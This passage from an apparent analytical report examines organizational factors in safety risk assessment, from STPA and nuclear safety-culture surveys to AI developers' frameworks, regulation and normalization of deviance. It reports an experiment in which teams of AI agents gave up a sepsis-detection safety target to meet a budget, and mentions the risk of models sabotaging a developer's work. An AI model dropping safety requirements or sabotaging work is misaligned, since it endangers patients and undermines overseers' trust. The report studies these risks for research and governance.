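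By 2001 NASA was building its own risk model of the shuttle, with one team at Johnson Space Center and another at Marshall analyzing different parts. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the software did not yet treat common causes of failure properly. The teams had included some links between their models, but dividing the work this way makes it easy to miss a failure that begins in one center's equipment and ends in the other's. Noticing this problem requires looking at the organization, even if the remedy is a better fault tree.

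### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that adding managers to a chain of failures is the wrong way to extend technical analysis. Accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers intended, because the components interact unsafely. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) instead treats safety as a problem of control. The hazard analysis based on this approach, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four main steps, which the chemical tank from the first section can illustrate.

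1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is injury from a burst tank. The hazard is a pressure higher than the tank can withstand, so the system must keep the pressure below that limit.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The operator controls the vent and reads the gauge. Managers control the maintenance budget and receive reports, and a regulator sets rules and receives inspection results. Instructions go down the diagram and information comes back up.
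3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe if the controller fails to take it when needed, takes it when it creates a danger, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For a maintenance shutdown, managers might never order one, order it three months late, or end it before anyone has retested the relief valve.
4. **Ask why a controller would do that.** Controllers act on what they believe about the system, and those beliefs can be wrong. Managers might think the valves work because their monthly report counts the inspections completed and omits the faults found. The remedy would be to change the report.

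STPA covers managers and regulators from the start, whereas a fault tree includes them only if someone thinks to add them. STPA also describes some mistakes better than an error rate can. In step 4, analysts look for failures like the one at Bhopal, where the night crew saw the high pressure reading but believed the gauge was broken.

STPA is still a technical perspective on an organization, much like Jay Forrester's models of companies. It works best when a manager would act differently with better information. But the director of the Supply System had the higher cost estimate and rejected it. An STPA analyst could record pressure from the bond sales as a reason, but would have to learn about it from someone, probably in an interview.

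STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether the late shutdown matters more than the misleading report. That may be an advantage where any probability would be a guess, but a manager with a limited budget still has to choose which problem to address.

AI researchers have begun to take up the method. Koessler and Schuett included it in their review of techniques that AI developers could borrow. An analyst applying it to a release decision would treat the executives as controllers and their approval as a control action. Approving a model before the evaluators had finished would be unsafe because it came too early, and the analyst would then ask what the executives believed about the missing results.

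Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, observe that people use STPA to identify risks from AI, but that standard risk formulas have no term for the organizational problems it finds. They propose multiplying the usual estimate of risk by a number between 0 and 2 that represents how well the technology, its operators and the organization fit together. A number above 1 raises the estimate. Their example is a system for fueling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI model warns operators 200 seconds before a leak could become flammable. They argue that adding a second system to monitor the AI could increase the risk if operators didn't understand it or didn't know which warning to trust, even though an ordinary event tree would show it as an improvement.

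The warning about complexity is sensible, but the formula is much less convincing. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated it. Its upper limit also means that the worst-run organization could at most double the risk. But in the four-safeguard example, poor maintenance raised the probability of total failure from one in 100 million to 41 in 100. A single multiplier can't represent a common cause, because it doesn't specify which safeguards fail together.

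### Do safer organizations have fewer accidents?

All these models assume that organizations differ in measurable ways that affect safety. Researchers usually survey workers about how much their employer values safety. They call the result the safety climate, or treat it as a measure of safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organization handles warnings and risks. They then calculate its correlation with accidents, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

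Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, summarize three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In all three, a better safety climate went with fewer accidents or injuries. Clarke found a correlation between climate and accidents with a magnitude of 0.22 across 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 across six that followed workers forward. Christian and colleagues found 0.39 for accidents across six studies, and Beus and colleagues found 0.24 for injury rates across 11. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about 5% to 15% of their variation.

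Morrow and colleagues surveyed workers at American nuclear plants in the summer of 2010. They invited 6,333 workers and used 2,876 responses from 63 sites, 97% of the sites then operating. They averaged the answers at each site and compared them with its safety record in 2010 and 2011. The table gives some of the results. A negative number means that plants with better scores had fewer problems, and parentheses mark results that were not statistically significant.

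| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | (−0.21) | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | (−0.22) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost in unplanned events | (−0.11) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | (0.01) | (−0.25) |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is therefore probably real, but it is too weak to be used to judge an individual plant. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that about 62% of the plants in the lower half for safety culture were also in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

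Some survey questions were much better predictors than others. Plants where workers readily questioned and reported problems had fewer complaints to the regulator in both years. Questions about personal responsibility for safety predicted little, because nearly everyone strongly agreed with them (the average answer was 6.54 out of 7).

The study can't show that a poor safety culture causes accidents. Workers answered the survey halfway through 2010, so a plant's recent shutdowns may have lowered its scores. An old plant with little money might also have unhappy workers and unreliable equipment. Clarke's higher figure for the forward-looking studies is evidence against the idea that accidents simply lower survey scores, but it comes from only six studies. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, safety climate affected workers' motivation and then their behavior. Behavior predicted the next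 year's accidents, but climate did not predict them directly.

The lack of a relationship with workplace accidents need not worry nuclear engineers, since a worker's fall and damage to a reactor core have different causes, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to put a survey score in a fault tree. No American plant melted down in those two years, so the study relied on smaller events. It is plausible that a culture that produces more shutdowns also produces more meltdowns, but this is untested.

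### An experiment with teams of AI agents

The best way to establish a cause is to change one thing and hold the rest constant, which is seldom possible with nuclear plants. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues could do this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) because their organizations consisted of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task using software tools. They gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), with all the agents running on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

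In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

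Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points, or another 16 or 17 of the 28 cases missed. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, three points. A developer could not have predicted these differences by testing the model alone.

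The researchers attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it once they noticed. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, using averages over the models. The last column shows how much of each gain these three behaviors statistically account for.

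| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One agent made safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file, including other agents' work. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The nuclear workers' nearly unanimous agreement that safety was their responsibility may call for similar caution, because people can all accept responsibility in general while nobody takes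 charge of a particular problem.

This is the clearest evidence so far that changing an organization can change how safe its product is. The explanation is less certain than the effect. Another AI model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or fixed the program. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but it also had access to the outcome of each run, which could still have influenced them. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Anthropic's fellowship program supported the work, and all the models were Anthropic's.

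AI agents also have no careers to protect and no boss who might fire them, so the results may not apply to companies of people. The results apply more directly to developers that use teams of agents. Such a developer could compare a team with and without a safety lead and include the difference in its risk analysis.

### Can good organizations prevent normal accidents?

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he developed after the Three Mile Island accident, implies that even these measurements would leave out the worst accidents. Some systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for or can quickly understand. Some are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.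 He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

More safeguards may not help, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that these high-reliability organizations agreed on the importance of safety, learned from small mistakes, used backups extensively, and combined central control with freedom for people on the spot to act. If these researchers are right, good organization can overcome the dangers Perrow described, and analysts have good reason to measure it.

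In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reject both conclusions. They point out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which makes the system loosely coupled. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay landings in bad weather. The high-reliability researchers themselves said that these organizations understood nearly all the technical aspects of their work. By contrast, NASA had granted waivers to fly the shuttle with unresolved problems in more than 3,000 of its just over 4,000 most critical components.

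Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because backups are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design, or separate its parts. Technical analysts can calculate some of the harm that backups do. For example, one shuttle study compared the benefit of extra power units with the added risk that their fuel would leak and explode.

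This seems the best answer to Perrow, but it does not refute his claim that some accidents will remain unforeseeable. His theory is also hard to test, because when a system operates safely for decades, a defender can say it must have been loosely coupled. A fair test would classify systems before anyone knew their accident records.

The high-reliability studies offer AI developers only limited reassurance. Developers understand far less about how their models work than an aircraft carrier's crew understands about landing aircraft, and they change their systems much more often. A company could copy the crew's habits and still lack the stable technical knowledge those habits depend on.

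### What resists quantification

A calculation can only include events that someone has thought of. Analysts can reserve some probability for surprises, but they have little basis for choosing the amount. Once someone mentions an event in an interview that the analysts had missed, technical analysis is usually the better way to work out how much it matters.

Some categories also depend on judgment. *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix published by the National Academies, considers a structure destroyed by a wave of a size that occurs once in 500 years. One analyst might call this bad luck, and another might say the designers should have allowed a larger margin. The share of accidents caused by human error therefore depends partly on what analysts count as an error. Recording the actual decision, including who chose the margin and what a larger one would have cost,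 avoids some of this difficulty.

People can also change their answers when a measurement has consequences. Nuclear workers had little obvious reason to overrate their plants in a research survey. But if a low score could delay the release of a new AI model, employees who owned shares in the company would have a reason to rate it too highly, and their managers would have a reason to encourage them.

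The small numbers of organizations and accidents also limit what researchers can measure. Researchers would need about 55 organizations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the 0.37 for reactor shutdowns, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Following each company for years would provide more data, but the companies and their models would change before the study ended.

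## What do AI developers' risk assessments say about the developers themselves?

A developer can easily describe how it makes decisions, even if its safety as an organization is hard to measure. It can write down who approves a release, who can overrule that person, and what it will do if a competitor releases a similar model first. Safety frameworks already contain some of this information, so readers can check how far the frameworks cover the developers as well as the models.

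The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

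### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

These documents are mostly technical. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it would create a new kind of danger, for instance by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended computer systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

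OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and could plausibly lead to harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to undo. Abilities that fail a criterion can go on a separate list for further research. All five criteria apply to what a model can do, so a cause inside the company, such as shortened testing, could not qualify even if it was dangerous.

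Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work. The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic would consider it reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was probably the cause. If the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean growing about 81-fold (9²).

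Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026. The company would not treat it as crossed if AI tools had made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else was slowing research enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define. The revision is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means a company could hand over much of its research to AI without reaching the threshold.

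Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its models' abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers the company's own conduct. Anthropic has to disclose goals it missed and notable changes to its safeguards. For some models that it put into internal use between reports, it must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

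### Who decides, and who can object?

Both companies set out who makes the final decision and who can challenge it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or someone the CEO designates |
| Advice | Internal experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticize it | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations |
| Board | Learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve it in one special case | Can review a decision and reverse it |
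| Staff | Can comment on the report and report breaches of the policy | Can report breaches and ask for a summary of the tests and the advice |
| Outside review | Compulsory for the most capable models if the public report omits important information | Mostly at the company's discretion |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The CEO or a delegate appoints its members to renewable one-year terms and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, but directors can use it only if they learn of a problem in time.

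OpenAI writes that the group provides a diversity of perspectives. Its members may come from many departments, but their task is to judge the strength of the evidence about catastrophic risk. This is probably the kind of team Linstone warned about, in which people from several fields all take the technical perspective. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while reducing severe risks. An engineer would see this as good sense, but from an organizational perspective, it gives advisers who owe their positions to the executives another reason to recommend less.

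Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, approve the risk report before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If outside review is required, the reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board does and has 30 days to comment. The reviewer therefore checks a decision the executives have already made. Public criticism could still influence the next decision, and Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

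The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when a comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous.

In July 2026 Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who see the full report. All staff with regular clearance used to receive it, but the company now promises it to at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer people can now notice if the full evidence does not support the conclusion.

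OpenAI dropped safety drills from its framework in 2025, giving them a lower priority so that it could concentrate on continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat safeguards such as filters. Drills can reveal organizational problems, such as an on-call employee not knowing who has the authority to shut a model down.

A developer may also fail to follow its own written rules. In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it did not design the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

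Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and they do look minor. In three of the four cases, its response included changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The extension may well have improved the tests, but relaxing a rule after breaking it can become a habit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for gradually accepting breaches because no disaster has followed. An outsider would need to see how Anthropic reached each decision to tell whether the changes were improvements or examples of this.

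### What happens if a rival releases first?

Both companies discuss competition more directly than any other organizational subject. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that in the original policy the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

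Anthropic abandoned the unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

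The current version makes commitments for particular situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

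None of these commitments covers the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which close competitors have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it promises only to follow a procedure. In the Risk Report, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must then approve the report.

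OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions sound strict, but a simple example shows how they could fail. Suppose that five developers offer models that could help with an attack, and an attacker tries all five. Each developer's safeguards fail one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model helps is

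1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Then one developer removes its safeguards altogether, so the attacker always succeeds. The other four can now argue, correctly, that weakening theirs would not add to the overall risk. Each lets its failure rate rise to 50%, which is still better than the careless developer's 100%. If the careless developer later restores its safeguards to their old level, the chance of a successful attack falls only to

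1 − 0.9 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

It would have fallen back to 41% if the others had not changed their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions would let it act like one of those four companies if it announced the change, and OpenAI does not specify when it would have to tighten its safeguards again. The effect would probably be smaller in practice because attackers may not have access to every model. Still, each developer's calculation can be right while the combined result is much worse, and assessing one model at a time would not reveal this.

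### Commercial incentives and the people in charge

Neither company lists its own commercial incentives among the risks it assesses, but Anthropic comes close. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and explains that public goals help it do work that would otherwise be hard to prioritize. Such work requires cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and Anthropic admits that it can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities." Anthropic thus clearly identifies an organizational cause of the difficulty, but its remedy is fairly weak. The goals are not binding and the company grades its own progress, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it failed to meet it.

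Anthropic also recognizes that money can bias a judgment about risk. Under its policy, an organization that reviews its Risk Reports, the individual reviewers and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in the company. They also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The policy sets no such conditions for the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. Any company would find it hard to set them, since executives normally have a stake in its success, but an organizational analysis would at least record the difference.

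Both frameworks contain very little about individuals, who appear mainly as office holders or security threats. Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate research restrict or monitor all employees, including the CEO, so that nobody can get around the rules on internal use. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders.

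These measures address possible misuse of a model by a CEO. But controls on access do not address the possibility that an honest CEO might misread the evidence, or believe so strongly in the company's mission that delay always seems the greater danger. Linstone would want to know what the decision-maker believes and fears, but a public policy is a poor place to record this because the policy has to remain usable when someone else takes the job.

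### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

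They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice among the 12. The table compares that score with the median.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has by far the largest gap, 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but still have to develop some of the methods for analyzing AI risks. Most companies have borrowed little. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and three others scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on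 internal audit.

Risk culture makes up only a small part of the rating. The overall figure of 54% matches the unweighted average of the four areas (53.75%), which suggests that governance counts for a quarter of the total. Culture is one of six topics within governance, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. If those six counted equally, culture would account for about 4% of a company's score, so a developer could ignore it and still score higher than all its competitors.

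Stelling and colleagues found that most companies reserve much discretion for themselves. These companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several measure their risk relative to that of competitors, which the researchers warn could weaken standards across the industry.

These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, and the researchers caution that this may differ from what the companies do. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, so a company could earn points for having a risk officer even if that officer never objects to anything. One of the raters, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from, and another group might have chosen different criteria. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and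 OpenAI's governance document, so they do not rate the current policies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas, and includes practices that are not in the frameworks.

Researchers have neglected governance too. Ziosi and colleagues review unsolved problems in the procedures organizations use to identify and control AI risks. To keep the project manageable, they leave out monitoring and review, communication, and record-keeping, which others group together as risk governance. They may add these subjects later, and they warn that an area with few listed problems may be poorly understood rather than in good shape.

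The review also distinguishes two meanings of risk. The general standard for risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. By that definition, losing customers to a competitor is a risk, and releasing a model early could reduce it. The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues prefer, ISO/IEC Guide 51, counts only harm to people. Two managers in the same company could therefore both say they were reducing risk while one argued for an earlier release and the other for a later one.

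### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require the largest developers to put some of this in writing. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks. The Act's duties for these companies took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

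The code deals with the organization more directly than the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories have to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the company and give those people enough resources. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. These examples resemble the questions whose answers predicted safety complaints at American nuclear plants.

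OpenAI's governance document is its public response to both laws. One of its 20 pages covers responsibility for managing risk, while four cover capability levels. It names the subsidiaries responsible for complying in America and Europe, assigns EU oversight to the Irish subsidiary's board, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company makes release decisions. It does not mention risk culture or commercial pressure. But it only summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, so the company may have told regulators more.

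OpenAI's governance document shows that a law can broaden an assessment. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria. The governance document covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU code, although OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. The document also counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

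California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public releases, and to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. Developers mostly decide what those practices are, and the law doesn't list signs of a healthy culture as the EU code does. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

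Fining a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Both companies also keep their own policies partly separate from their legal obligations. OpenAI names the governance document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. Anthropic writes that it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. This lets each company keep ambitious goals that would be risky to put in a legal document, but the more demanding promises may also be harder to enforce.

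### Why developers concentrate on capabilities

Developers have good reason to focus on what their models can do. An outside evaluator can give the same test to models from several companies, repeat it, and publish the method. Nobody can yet do that for a company's safety culture. Even at nuclear plants, scores on safety culture surveys were only weakly related to safety records.

That argument applies to culture scores but not to the rest of governance. A developer can record who can stop a release, and whether the board sees the evidence before or after the decision, without measuring anything. In the ratings, the companies' best written practices score nearly twice as high for governance as for risk analysis. On paper at least, developers have found governance easier to do well than risk analysis.

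Capability tests are also becoming less decisive. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like." It responded by publishing an additional report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The more a test result depends on judgment, the more it matters who makes that judgment, what they stand to gain, and who can disagree with them.

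A company can partly protect itself with a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a good organizational rule for a technical weakness, and it doesn't require surveying anyone's attitudes.

Developers can also reply that a public document understates what they do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) supports this reply. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI describes these steps as part of an approach that goes beyond its existing framework. The new monitoring is also a substantial commitment, since it uses roughly 20%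 as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The same document also shows that a developer can do less than a reader might assume. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not monitored all the training runs in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. Outsiders learned this only after the incident.

OpenAI was also late in updating its Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, and that it would halt development of any model that did until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, it determined that its model Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI described stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra, under which some training continued, and was still promising to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*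 confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

The new safeguards may have been good enough to satisfy the original rule. But OpenAI specified them under pressure, with the model already in training, which is what writing a rule in advance is meant to prevent. The capability evaluation identified the danger, but OpenAI was late in preparing for it, and no test of the model would have measured that delay.

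OpenAI has since begun to write down more of its procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover operational practices and incident investigation as well as technical safeguards. They treat a full safety case as a long-term aim, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors. In November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

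Some basic facts about a developer remain hard to establish from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. The governance document OpenAI published in May lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes, but an outsider can't tell from a job title how many people do the work or whether anyone listens to them.

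## What part did organizations play in AI incidents and release decisions?

A safety policy describes how a company intends to make decisions, but after an incident outsiders can sometimes learn how its staff actually made them, because investigators or the company may publish what employees knew and what they did about it. Diane Vaughan used this kind of evidence to develop the idea of the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, and in 2026 researchers began applying the idea to AI developers in detail.

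### The Challenger launch

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

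In her 1996 study, Vaughan asked why experienced people had approved the Challenger launch. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights and had openly documented the damage. But the shuttle returned each time, and people at NASA gradually came to accept the erosion. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. By 1986, anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe, whereas engineers had previously had to show that it was safe.

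Vaughan concluded that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. In the more familiar account, managers knowingly trade lives for money. The difference affects which remedies would work, because the threat of punishment does little to deter people who don't see a risk, though it may deter those who knowingly take one.

Past success was weak evidence in any case. Challenger's last launch was the program's 25th. If every flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

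(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 38%.

The earlier flights were even weaker evidence about this launch, because they had taken place in warmer weather.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They look in AI companies for four mechanisms drawn from earlier research on organizational failure.

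Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution. In AI, this pressure comes from competition among a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, both the model and the tests seem to be good.

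Structural secrecy occurs when the division of labor keeps a warning from the people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling minor faults informally, without reporting them. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. AI developers likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and judge the results.

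The evidence is strongest for weak oversight, because the companies' policies are public and show who makes the decisions. Evidence for the mechanisms inside companies is more limited. Barkett and colleagues rely partly on safety researchers who resigned and complained that their employers put products first, but people who resign in protest are not representative of staff. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, but researchers who set out to apply the idea are likely to find examples of it.

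Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They chose the accidents they studied because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. Full evidence becomes available only after a failure. AI companies are also more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and a revised safety policy can equally be a sign of learning or of drift.

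Under one proposed test, a company counts as learning if it revises its policies in response to new information about safety, and as drifting if it revises them in response to competitors. By this test, Anthropic's decision to give up its unconditional promise to pause looks like drift, because the company justified it by what rivals might do. OpenAI's wider monitoring after July 2026 looks like learning. The test is useful for a long series of revisions, but it would misjudge some individual ones, because competitors' actions can make a promise pointless and a company can say so honestly.

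### Six lessons from older disasters

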